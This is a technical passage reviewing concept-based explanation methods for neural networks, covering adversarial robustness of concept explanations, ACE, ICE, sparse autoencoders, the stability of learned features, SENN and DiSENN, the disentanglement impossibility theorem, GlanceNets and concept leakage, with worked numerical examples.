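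The size of the input changes in Sinha and colleagues' attacks is hard to judge because they give limits of 0.2 for birds, 30 for MNIST and 10 for x-rays without stating the units. Their formulas keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and on that scale a limit of 30 would not restrict anything. Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.4 on the birds increased the success rate of the erasure attack from 65% to 99%. With the defence, the rate rose only from 23% to 31%.

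Text has no equivalent of a barely visible change. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), replacing "Depot" with the programming term "UITableView" in a headline about Office Depot's profits reduced the overlap between the active concepts from 100% to 23.8%. One word can therefore change most of the explanation, but the new headline is partly nonsense and no longer names the company, so some of the concepts should change.

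### What robust training costs

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on attacked images and repeated the stomach test:

| Network | Training | Attack success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

The defence reduced the attack's success by about two thirds but lowered accuracy by around 20 percentage points. Few users would accept that loss for an explanation that an attacker can still manipulate in about a third of cases.

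The defence used by Sinha and colleagues reduced accuracy less. On birds, the error rate rose from 19% for the ordinary jointly trained model to 28% for the defended one, and the error in the concepts rose from 13% to 18%. The defended model therefore misclassified almost 50% more birds, although they describe the errors with and without the defence as similar. On the knee x-rays, the error in the predicted grade rose from 0.38 to 0.45, while the error in the concepts fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.53.

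Ordinary disturbances are much easier to defend against than deliberate attacks, for which protection is incomplete. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images, regardless of species, the ResNet-18 network scored 76.3% on the original test images, slightly better than the 75.8% it scored when trained without compression. The ResNet-34 version lost about two points. The similarity scores became much less erratic, though not completely stable. A developer who knows which disturbances to expect can therefore greatly reduce the problem with little loss of accuracy.

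This drawback may also depend on the task. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved performance on recordings that differ from the training data. The paper also describes an attack on a prototype network for bird sounds that pushes the code of a recording towards a randomly chosen prototype. Adversarial training made the prototypes more stable under this attack.

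None of these defences was tested on a SENN with unlabelled concepts, although Zheng and colleagues had suggested adversarial training for such a model in 2019. Sinha and colleagues' method can't be transferred directly, because it needs concept labels to define the right answer for an altered image. Without labels, a developer could train the encoder to give the original and altered images similar activations. The reconstruction and prediction losses would then have to keep the concepts informative, because an encoder could also meet this requirement by giving every image the same activations.

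## Concepts extracted from networks already trained (from 2019)

The networks described so far learn their concepts or prototypes during training. Since 2019, other researchers have extracted concepts from networks that were already trained. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations of one layer (the numbers it passes to the next layer), and look for a set of concepts that accounts for them. This doesn't change the network, so it loses no accuracy.

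Unlike SENN's autoencoder, which reconstructs pixels, these methods reconstruct activations. The late layers of a good classifier have already dropped much of what doesn't matter for the class, so the concepts don't need to encode details such as the thickness of a pen stroke. However, the extracted concepts are not part of the network's computation, as SENN's are. They only approximate it, so someone has to check how good the approximation is.

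### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which explains how a classifier recognises one class, such as "police van". Users of Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues' method have to supply the concepts, but ACE finds them itself:

1. It cuts about 50 images of the class into segments, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It does this three times per image, with 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
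2. It resizes each segment to a full image, runs it through the network and records the activations of a late layer.
3. It sorts the segments into clusters with similar activations and discards those far from the centre of their cluster. Each cluster is a concept.
4. It scores each concept's importance with Kim and colleagues' method.

For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, but not the asphalt. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the network had learned a real regularity that a user might not have thought to test.

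The score in step 4 reflects how many of the class's images a concept helps with, not how much it helps, so they also tested the concepts directly. On 1,000 images from 100 classes, removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. These results are good evidence that the network uses the segments, and that for some classes it hardly needs their usual arrangement.

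### From clusters to degrees

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ACE treats each segment as either belonging to a concept or not, and discards some segments. Such an explanation can't be turned back into a prediction to measure how much it left out.

The ICE method works on the network's last feature map, a grid of locations with a list of channel values at each. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each list as a sum of a few concept directions, each multiplied by a score. The directions and scores can't contain negative numbers. For a new image, ICE keeps the directions fixed and computes only the scores. It illustrates a concept with the images that have the highest average score for it, and highlights the parts of each image where the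 score is high.

Since ICE can rebuild the feature map from the scores, Zhang and colleagues passed the rebuilt map through the rest of the network and compared the result with the original prediction. Using 5 to 50 concepts per class, they tested NMF, clustering, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering was worst. But PCA's concepts were harder for people to interpret than NMF's. In one of the experiments, participants matched an image to the right concept 37.8% of the time with PCA and 74.4% with NMF.

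They also suggest that a developer who cannot accept an approximate explanation could make the predictions from the rebuilt map instead. The extracted concepts would then be part of the computation, as concepts are in a SENN. With 30 or more concepts, predicting this way lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

### One objective with different constraints

These methods look different but have the same core, as *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) showed. Let aᵢ be the activations for the i-th image, segment or location. Each method looks for concept directions dⱼ and concept activations zᵢⱼ that minimise

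Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − Σⱼ zᵢⱼdⱼ‖²

This is the squared reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The encoder computes the activations z from a, and the decoder adds up the directions. The methods differ in the constraint they add. Zhang and colleagues explain the consequences with an imaginary layer that has one channel for "mouth" and one for "eyes". Suppose one picture has the activations (4, 0), with only a mouth visible, another has (0, 4), with only eyes, and a third has (3, 3), with both:

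| Method | Constraint | Concepts found in the example |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering (ACE) | Each input has exactly one concept, with an activation of 1 | Two clusters: the third picture has to share one with the first or the second |
| PCA | The directions are perpendicular | "Mouth minus eyes" and "mouth plus eyes" |
| NMF (ICE) | No negative numbers | "Mouth" and "eyes" |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small neural network computes the activations, and only a few can be active at once | With one active at a time: "mouth", "eyes" and "mouth with eyes" |

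PCA first subtracts the average picture, so its first concept has an activation of 2.8 for the picture of the mouth, −2.8 for the picture of the eyes and 0 for the picture with both. The decoder recovers all three pictures exactly from this code, but a reader would take the 0 to mean that the third picture has neither part. NMF gets the natural answer here partly because two of the pictures show only one part. If every picture had both, other pairs of non-negative directions could fit equally well.

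*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list but puts ICE under PCA, which Zhang and colleagues had tested and rejected in favour of NMF. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the comparison to concept bottleneck models, where labels determine the directions.

### An ICE explanation step by step

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes ICE and the other methods as concept autoencoders fitted to one layer. If a(x) is the layer's activations, E and D are the encoder and decoder, and g is the rest of the network, then the original output is g(a(x)) and the concept encoder is h(x) = E(a(x)). The explanation describes g(D(h(x))), the output the network would give from the reconstructed activations.

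Here is an ICE explanation of the score for "zebra", with invented numbers. The feature map has four locations and three channels. The network averages each channel over the locations, multiplies the averages by the class weights w = (2, 1, −2), and adds a constant of 0.1. ICE has found two concept directions, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

- **Concept score.** At the four locations, concept 1 has the values 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so its score is their average, 0.8. Concept 2 has 0, 0, 0 and 1.2, with an average of 0.3.
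- **Weight.** A concept's weight is its direction multiplied by the class weights. Concept 1 gets (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (0 × −2) = 3, and concept 2 gets −2.
- **Contribution.** This is the score times the weight.

| | Representative images | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | Striped flanks | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Concept 2 | Dry grass | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

The contributions and the constant add up to 2.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.9. Each concept's four values also form a coarse map, which ICE uses to highlight the flank and the patch of grass in this image.

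The weights play the same role as SENN's relevance scores, but they are the same for every image because everything after the feature map is linear. For the same reason, a concept's contribution is the same whether we measure it by removing the concept or by adding it to an empty explanation. Removing the grass concept raises the score from 1.9 to 2.5, and adding it to an empty explanation lowers the score from 0.1 to −0.5, so its contribution is −0.6 either way. If ICE explained an earlier layer, with nonlinear steps after it, the two measurements could differ.

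As with SENN's top examples, the representative images play no part in this arithmetic.

### What completeness guarantees

The explanation's terms add up to 1.9, but the network's actual output may differ. Suppose the true channel averages are (0.9, 0.7, 0.3), while the concepts reconstruct them as (0.8, 0.8, 0.3). The network's score is then 1.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.0, so the explanation's total is 0.1 too low.

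Kůr and colleagues prove a limit on this gap:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The fidelity error is the typical difference between the network's output and the output from the reconstructed activations. The completeness error is the smallest typical error that any function could achieve when predicting the network's output from the concepts. L is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. In the zebra example, L is the length of w, which is 3, and the reconstructed averages are 0.14 away from the true ones. The guarantee therefore limits the error to 0.42, and the actual error is 0.1.

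The guarantee holds for any encoder and decoder, however they were found, and its limit on the fidelity error is conservative. Kůr and colleagues fitted five kinds of autoencoder to a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit for every method, and one layer further back it was about a tenth. Much of the reconstruction error lies in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Training a new final step to predict the outputs from the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the decoder had lost little of the information in them.

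The errors are averages over a set of images, so the error for an individual explanation can be much larger. The guarantee for contributions also applies to class scores, but it doesn't carry over directly to probabilities because the softmax is nonlinear.

The larger limitation is that a set of concepts can be complete without being meaningful. In the example with mouths and eyes, PCA reconstructs every picture exactly, so "mouth minus eyes" is part of a complete set of concepts. Any other mixture that the decoder can undo, such as the mixed code of the four-pixel autoencoder, can also be part of a complete set. A concept autoencoder that simply copied the activations would also be complete. Kůr and colleagues say that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation.

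### Sparse autoencoders

NMF and clustering become slow on very large collections of activations. A sparse autoencoder scales better because it learns from small batches, as other neural networks do. Its encoder usually has a single layer, which computes each concept activation as

zⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·a + βⱼ)

where wⱼ and βⱼ are learned. Training either adds the usual sparsity penalty or, in the TopK version, keeps only the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. There are usually several times as many concepts as channels in the layer. (Researchers in this field normally call the concepts "features".)

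In an image model, a is the list of activations for an image or one patch of it. In a language model, a is the list of activations for one token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. A person or a language model then names each concept from the images or passages that activate it most, much as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola named a handful of digit concepts. Among 16,000 concepts from the image model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found one for the shadows of dogs and another that is active on barbers but not on their customers.

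### How far the strongest examples can be trusted

A name based on the strongest examples assumes that a high activation means the concept is present. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, tested this on images and texts in which people had labelled where each concept occurs. Most labelled tokens did not have unusually high activations. In one image data set, even at the best layer, only about 40% of a concept's tokens had a higher activation than 98% of the tokens from images without it. But most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level. Detecting concepts in everyday photographs from these extreme activations alone gave an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.83, against 0.67 when they averaged over all tokens and 0.69 when they prompted the model.

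This supports the practice of choosing the strongest examples, but it also limits how the resulting name can be used. Including activations outside the top 5–10% for a concept made detection worse. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the activations for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog. A user who reads "person: moderately active" in an explanation could easily conclude that the picture contains a person. Goldberg and colleagues used labels to obtain these directions, and the problem may well be worse for the concepts of a sparse autoencoder, which learns them without labels.

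A concept's top images do not always have something clear in common. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) checked top images against human-annotated attributes and found that they shared all the attributes for one concept but not for another. *Prototypes of the Mind*, which relates concepts from an image model to brain activity, looked at the sparse autoencoder concepts that best predict activity in a brain area responsive to faces. The top images for these concepts were a mix of faces and text. The paper's own method, which learns 1,000 directions by predicting the next patch of an image, gave close-up faces for the same area. The researchers made this comparison by eye.

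A good name for a concept should also fit images that the person or model naming it hasn't seen. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a model describes a concept from five top images, and a second copy of the model tries to pick that description out of five candidates. Guessing would rank the right description third on average. The second copy sees the same five images, so the test doesn't show whether the description fits the concept in other images. The test also covers only the 100 concepts that scored best on a measure of having a single meaning.

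*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses a more demanding test. A language model gets an explanation of a concept and has to predict which of two images activates the concept more. The test covers 1,000 concepts, with five image pairs each. The explanation can be a text, the top-activating images alone, or those images together with the lowest-activating ones. Comparing the last two shows how much it matters to leave out the lowest images. The benchmark excludes concepts that are active on most images or mainly on backgrounds, which are probably among the hardest to name.

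Scores that are easier to compute are a poor substitute. Kůr and colleagues cite SAEBench, a benchmark for language models, as evidence that a sparse autoencoder can improve on these scores without doing better in practical tests. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) adds that researchers lacked data with known concepts for testing sparse autoencoders on complex images.

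A concept may have a clear meaning and still not affect the output, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Testing this requires changing the concept and checking whether the output changes. *Prototypes of the Mind* trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the concept activations. Setting 20 face concepts to zero removed faces and left most of the scene unchanged, while raising them made eyes and mouths appear in objects. This is better evidence that the concepts encode faces than a grid of faces would be, because it also shows what happens when the concepts are absent. But it only shows what the generator can draw from the concepts, and finding out whether another network uses them to classify images would require a test on that network.

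### Different concepts from a second run

If the concepts are really in the network, repeating the extraction should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model and the same text, changing only the random starting values. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 concepts, only 30% were shared between runs. They conclude that the concepts are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of what the model "truly" uses.

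Fel and colleagues found the same problem in image models. To compare two runs, they pair up the concepts in the best possible way and average the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are their results on DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Variation in the activations explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
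| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

They interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survived from one run to the next and half were new. The average alone can't establish this, since it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. But in one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the next, so a user could get a different explanation of the same prediction from the same network.

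How much this instability between training runs matters depends on the number of concepts and on which ones change. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-concept sparse autoencoder five times, and on average 93.3% of the concepts matched between runs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable concepts carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

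They also found that unstable concepts can be different descriptions of the same thing. Two runs may identify the same plane in the space of activations as important but describe it with different axes, just as the codes (z₁, z₂) and (u₁, u₂) described the same four-pixel images. The plane is reproducible, but people see examples for each axis, and those examples change between runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that developers report stability along with the reconstruction error, which would at least warn users about the instability.

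### Tying concepts to the data

The archetypal sparse autoencoder of Fel and colleagues, in the last row of the table, requires each concept direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the activations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), a direction can be (2, 2) or (3, 1), but not (5, −1). This resembles how ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with part of a training image, except that an average of several images may not look like any of them.

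Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version also lets each direction move slightly away from the averages. It reconstructs the activations almost as well as the TopK version and is far more stable.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that much of this stability comes from how the comparison was set up. Sparse autoencoder training is random in its starting values and in the order of the data. An ordinary sparse autoencoder starts each run from different random directions, while the archetypal one always starts from the same cluster centres, which may be why its runs end up close together. The paper also argues that the stability measure favours directions near the average of the data, since such directions resemble each other anyway.

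The objection about the starting point is convincing, because in Fel and colleagues' published code every concept begins as one of the fixed cluster centres. A method that always returned its starting point would be perfectly stable, so repeatability is weak evidence that the concepts are right. One of their results is also consistent with the second objection. By a measure called stable rank, the relaxed archetypal directions are spread over about 6 dimensions and the TopK directions over about 142. They regard the low number as a sign of good structure, but directions that all lean the same way would produce it too.

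Other results in their paper do not depend on comparing runs. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether each kind of object had a concept that was active when it appeared. With DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed archetypal version and 81.4% for TopK. This suggests that staying near the data helps to find real objects, although the test used exactly as many concepts as there were objects, and that number is unknown for ordinary photographs. A second test measured how closely the concepts match the directions that a classifier uses for its classes. For one network and 32,000 concepts, the relaxed version with the most freedom scored 0.56 and TopK scored 0.17. With 512 concepts, the relaxed version scored only 0.12, below TopK's 0.17.

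### Choosing which images to show

Even if the concepts are stable, their apparent meaning depends on which images people see. To make the concepts coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues designed ACE to remove segments that did not fit their cluster, such as a patch of grass that appeared in only one picture of a police van. People who later found ACE's concepts coherent were judging the clusters after this removal.

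*Prototypes of the Mind* includes an optional step that takes the 50 images with the highest average activation for a concept and keeps only 20 that resemble each other. If all 20 show zebras, a reader can't tell whether 48 of the 50 images showed zebras or whether only 30 did and the rest showed striped shirts.

The paper's appendix shows images for the same concepts with and without this step. According to the researchers, the step changes which images appear but not what the concepts mean. The concepts for the face area still show faces seen from the front, those for a body area show sports scenes, and those for a word area show text. This is reassuring, and few papers make such a comparison. But the appendix covers only the top four of 1,000 concepts for each of a few brain areas, and these may be unusually clear. It also gives no coherence score, so readers must compare the two sets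 by eye, after reading the paper's description of each concept.

For every concept, the researchers could easily report how many of the 50 images belonged to the group they chose from, which would separate the concept with 48 zebras from the one with 30. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* takes the 20 strongest images and picks the five that differ most from each other, rather than filtering for similarity. A description that fits all five is more likely to fit the images in between. However, one odd image among the 20 is almost certain to be picked, so a concept that is nearly always about zebras may look less consistent than it is.

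## A reproduction, disentangled concepts, and what unlabelled data can determine (from 2020)

In 2020, four graduate students (Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and Omar Elbaghdadi) rebuilt SENN to see whether they could reproduce its results. Their review, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reports that they matched its accuracy but rarely got an explanation that made sense. They then gave SENN a new concept encoder designed to keep the meanings of different concepts separate, but this only partly helped. Other researchers had already proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such a separation, and later work has looked for labels or assumptions that can.

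### What the students could reproduce

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had not officially released code, and a public implementation seemed to contain a major bug, so the students worked from the paper. Their networks scored 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS, within about a percentage point of the 2018 figures. They note that both data sets are simple, so these scores do not show that SENN can match the best ordinary networks.

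Accuracy fell as the penalty for unstable explanations grew in both the 2018 paper and the students' reproduction, but the students found a significantly larger drop. Their software trains one network per penalty setting by default, so if they kept that default, chance may account for part of the difference.

The explanations were the main disappointment. The students struggled to find a digit whose explanation made sense, and any they found was not typical of the rest. This matters because the 2018 paper illustrated its digit concepts with two explained images, too few to show how often the explanations work. However, the students also judged by eye and gave no count. They add that calling the original results invalid would be too harsh, since many factors influence an experiment.

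They blamed SENN's use of top examples, because choosing the highest activations over the lowest is arbitrary, and its use of sparsity, because sparsity does not keep the concepts' meanings distinct.

### A β-VAE as the concept encoder

The students replaced SENN's autoencoder with a β-VAE, a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An ordinary encoder turns an input into a single point in latent space. A VAE's encoder turns it into a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each dimension, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random draw. With a β-VAE, the concept loss becomes

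L_h = reconstruction error + β Σᵢ ½(μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the input's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 in every dimension. A dimension with those values for every input has no penalty, but it carries no information. A mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5 give a penalty of 0.82, or 3.27 when β is 4. Training therefore uses a dimension only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. The sample settings published with the students' code use five concepts, pretrain the autoencoder with β = 1, and then raise β to 4.

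The dimensions of a standard Gaussian are independent, so the students hoped that a higher β would make each concept follow one independent factor of variation, such as the width or the slant of a digit. They call the result DiSENN, for "disentangled SENN". It uses μᵢ as the activation of concept i, and the rest of the network works as before.

The new encoder also let them replace top examples with generated prototypes. To illustrate concept i, they encode an image and change the concept's value in equal steps from μᵢ − q to μᵢ + q, where q is a quantile of the concept's values, keeping the other concepts fixed. They then decode each version to produce a row of images. This procedure is called a latent traversal. In one of their figures, the digit's width changes along the first row and its angle along the second.

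A traversal shows the whole range of a concept instead of one end. The top examples of the slant concept described earlier were both 7s, so a viewer could take it for a detector of 7s. A traversal would make this mistake less likely by showing one digit leaning left, standing upright and leaning right. It would also reveal that u₁ in the four-pixel autoencoder is a mixed concept, because raising u₁ by 0.1 brightens the top row by 0.06 and the bottom row by 0.08.

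Traversals work only if small changes in the code produce gradual changes in the image. An ordinary autoencoder's latent space can have discontinuities that make the codes harder to interpret, which *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks* gives as one reason for a similar project that equipped SENN with a supervised β-VAE. Even in a smooth latent space, a traversal shows what the decoder produces for a given activation, but the encoder may respond to something in real images that the decoder does not produce. The row of images can also look different if the traversal starts from another digit.

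In the students' explanation of a 7, the row for the second concept shows a round blob that opens at its left corner, becomes a 7 and then turns into a diagonal stroke. The concept counted in favour of 7 and against 5, which fits the pictures. But this sequence of shapes is hard to describe as one property, and the students acknowledge that concepts 1 and 2 still overlapped. They consider the problem reduced but not solved. Their evidence for the improvement is the figures, since they did not test whether other people understood the new concepts better. A later paper also claimed that raising β need not make a β-VAE's units focus on more different features, and *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"* set out to check that paper's claims.

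### Rotating the concepts

Training may fail to separate meanings because nothing in the loss favours the separated version. Suppose that an encoder has two concepts, one for how striped a picture is and one for how red it is. A second encoder turns the axes by 45 degrees:

v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

| Picture | Original code (z₁, z₂) | Rotated code (v₁, v₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey stripes | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
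| Plain red | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Red stripes | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.12, 0) |

The top example for the first concept is the picture with grey stripes in the original code and the one with red stripes in the rotated code. A viewer might therefore name the concept "stripes" in the original code and "red stripes" in the rotated one. But a decoder can undo the rotation, just as it could undo the mixing of the four-pixel codes, so reconstruction error does not distinguish the two encoders.

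SENN's other main losses don't rule out the rotation either. If the relevance network rotates its scores in the same way, the sum of the products stays the same. Suppose the picture with grey stripes has relevance scores of (1, 3) for some class. Stripes contribute 2 × 1 = 2 and redness contributes 0 × 3 = 0, for a total of 2. After the rotation, the relevance scores are (2.83, 1.41) and the contributions are 4 and −2, which also add up to 2. The prediction loss is therefore unchanged. So is the stability penalty ‖hᵀJ_θ‖, because the rotation affects both h and the changes in θ, and cancels out. But the explanation has changed from one concept in favour of the class to one in favour and one against.

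The β-VAE penalty has the same weakness. The part that depends on the means, ½(μ₁² + μ₂²), is 2 for the grey stripes before and after the rotation. If the two spreads are equal, the rest of the penalty doesn't change either. If they differ, the encoder can't represent the rotated distribution exactly, because it stores one spread per dimension and no correlation between dimensions. A β-VAE can therefore favour some axes over others, but which ones depends on how precisely the decoder needs each number, and they may not be axes a person could name.

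A sparsity penalty does distinguish the codes, but it favours separate concepts only if they rarely occur together. The absolute values in the table add up to 7 for the original code, which keeps the concepts separate, and 7.8 for the rotated one, so the penalty favours the original. If the data contained three pictures with red stripes instead of one, the totals would be 13 and 12.0, and the penalty would favour the rotated code.

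### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem goes far beyond rotations. They assume that some process first draws a list of d factors, z, and then produces an image x from them. Their theorem applies if there are at least two factors and the factors are independent, so that their joint density is the product p(z₁) × … × p(z_d). Under these conditions, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

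- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

A second process could have f(z) as its factors instead of z, with the same distribution, and undo f before producing the image. It would generate the same images with the same frequencies. A learned code that perfectly separates the factors of one process would mix all the factors of the other. The images alone don't determine which process produced them, so a method that uses only the images can't guarantee that it has separated the right factors.

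For independent Gaussian factors with equal spread, f can be a 45-degree rotation. A rotation alone doesn't work for factors spread uniformly between 0 and 1, because the rotated square no longer covers the same region, but the theorem still holds. In that case, f can convert each value into the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5), for example, becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). The new factors are again uniform and independent, and each depends on both of the old ones.

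The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a method may still succeed in practice if its preference suits extra structure in the real data. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up to the original paper, success requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions built into the model lead it to a particular solution, and the assumptions about the data ensure that this solution is the right one. In the stripes example, the sparsity penalty provides the preference, and how often red and stripes occur together determines whether that preference is correct. The theorem also covers only independent factors, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

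### What 12,000 models showed

Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE, including the β-VAE, on seven data sets of simple images with known factors, such as shape, size and position. For each combination they tried six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored each model on how well it separated the known factors.

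The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random start. A lucky run with a poor setting often scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one. Reconstruction error and the other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the lucky runs, so someone with only unlabelled data could not depend on them to choose a run.

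Settings chosen on one data set were also little help on another. When the same disentanglement score was used on both, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59.3% of the time. When the scores differed, this fell to 54.9%.

One finding from Locatello and colleagues may help explain why DiSENN's concepts overlapped. Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the encoder's random draws less dependent on each other, as intended, but made the dimensions of its means more dependent. DiSENN uses the means as its concept activations, so a higher β could undermine the students' reason for introducing it. The students did not measure this, and their small network on MNIST may behave differently. A model that separates the known factors of simple images should be easier to explain, but Locatello and colleagues did not measure interpretability, so their scores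 do not show that people understand such a model.

### Labels for some of the examples

If unlabelled data leave the concepts undetermined, labelling part of the data may settle them. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, take this approach. They assume that some of the factors behind the data make sense to the user, and call the learned concepts interpretable if they are *aligned* with those factors. Alignment has two conditions:

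- **Disentanglement.** Each such factor has a matching concept, and fixing the factor fixes the concept's value, whatever the other factors do.
- **Monotonicity.** The concept only rises, or only falls, as its factor increases.

Suppose the factor is the size of a shape, from 1 to 5. A concept equal to size squared is aligned. A concept equal to (size − 3)² is disentangled because it depends only on size, but its value is 4 for both the smallest and the largest shapes. Its top examples would be a confusing mix of the two. The definition also allows more than one concept to follow the same factor.

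Marconato and colleagues infer from the impossibility theorem that alignment is impossible without supervision, and call this a core limitation of approaches like SENN. This is too strong if it means that unlabelled data can never determine the concepts, since it can under suitable assumptions. But SENN does not guarantee alignment, even with its class labels, because rotating the concepts and relevance scores together leaves every prediction unchanged.

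A GlanceNet is a VAE with a linear classifier on top. It differs from DiSENN in several ways:

1. It divides the code into concepts, which the classifier uses, and other values, which only help to reconstruct the input. Details such as the thickness of a stroke therefore don't have to take up a concept if they don't affect the class.
2. It replaces the single standard Gaussian with one Gaussian per class. The centre of each serves as a learned prototype of the class.
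3. It adds a penalty, weighted by γ, for concepts that differ from their labels. Only part of the data needs such labels.

The researchers compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on two artificial data sets, one of simple shapes and one of objects held by a robotic arm, and on photographs of celebrities. They trained on each data set with concept labels for five different shares of the images, from 1% to 100%. They measured alignment by how much a linear model has to mix the concepts to recover the true factors. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of the 15 comparisons and about as accurate as the bottleneck models in 14. When all the training photographs had concept labels, GlanceNets' advantage in alignment on the celebrity data was almost 8%.

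Labels for 1% of the images were enough for very high alignment on the artificial data, where the images cover nearly every combination of factors. On the celebrity photographs, both kinds of model performed poorly with 1% labelled and improved with more labels. The researchers also used only the ten of the 40 labelled attributes that concept bottleneck models could learn well. A medical data set could therefore need much more labelling than the artificial results suggest.

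### Leakage

Even a fully labelled concept can carry information beyond its meaning, a problem known as leakage. Marconato and colleagues repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues that demonstrates this. A model learns two concepts, "4" and "5", from labelled MNIST images of only those digits. A linear classifier then predicts from the two activations whether *other* digits are even or odd. If the concepts meant only "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", they would be useless for this task, since no test image shows either digit.

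The researchers measure leakage as twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. The concept bottleneck model had about 28% leakage, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. The labels had taught the model how to respond to 4s and 5s, but not to a 9 or a 6. A 9 can look like a 4, for example, so the model's activations can partly reveal which digit it is.

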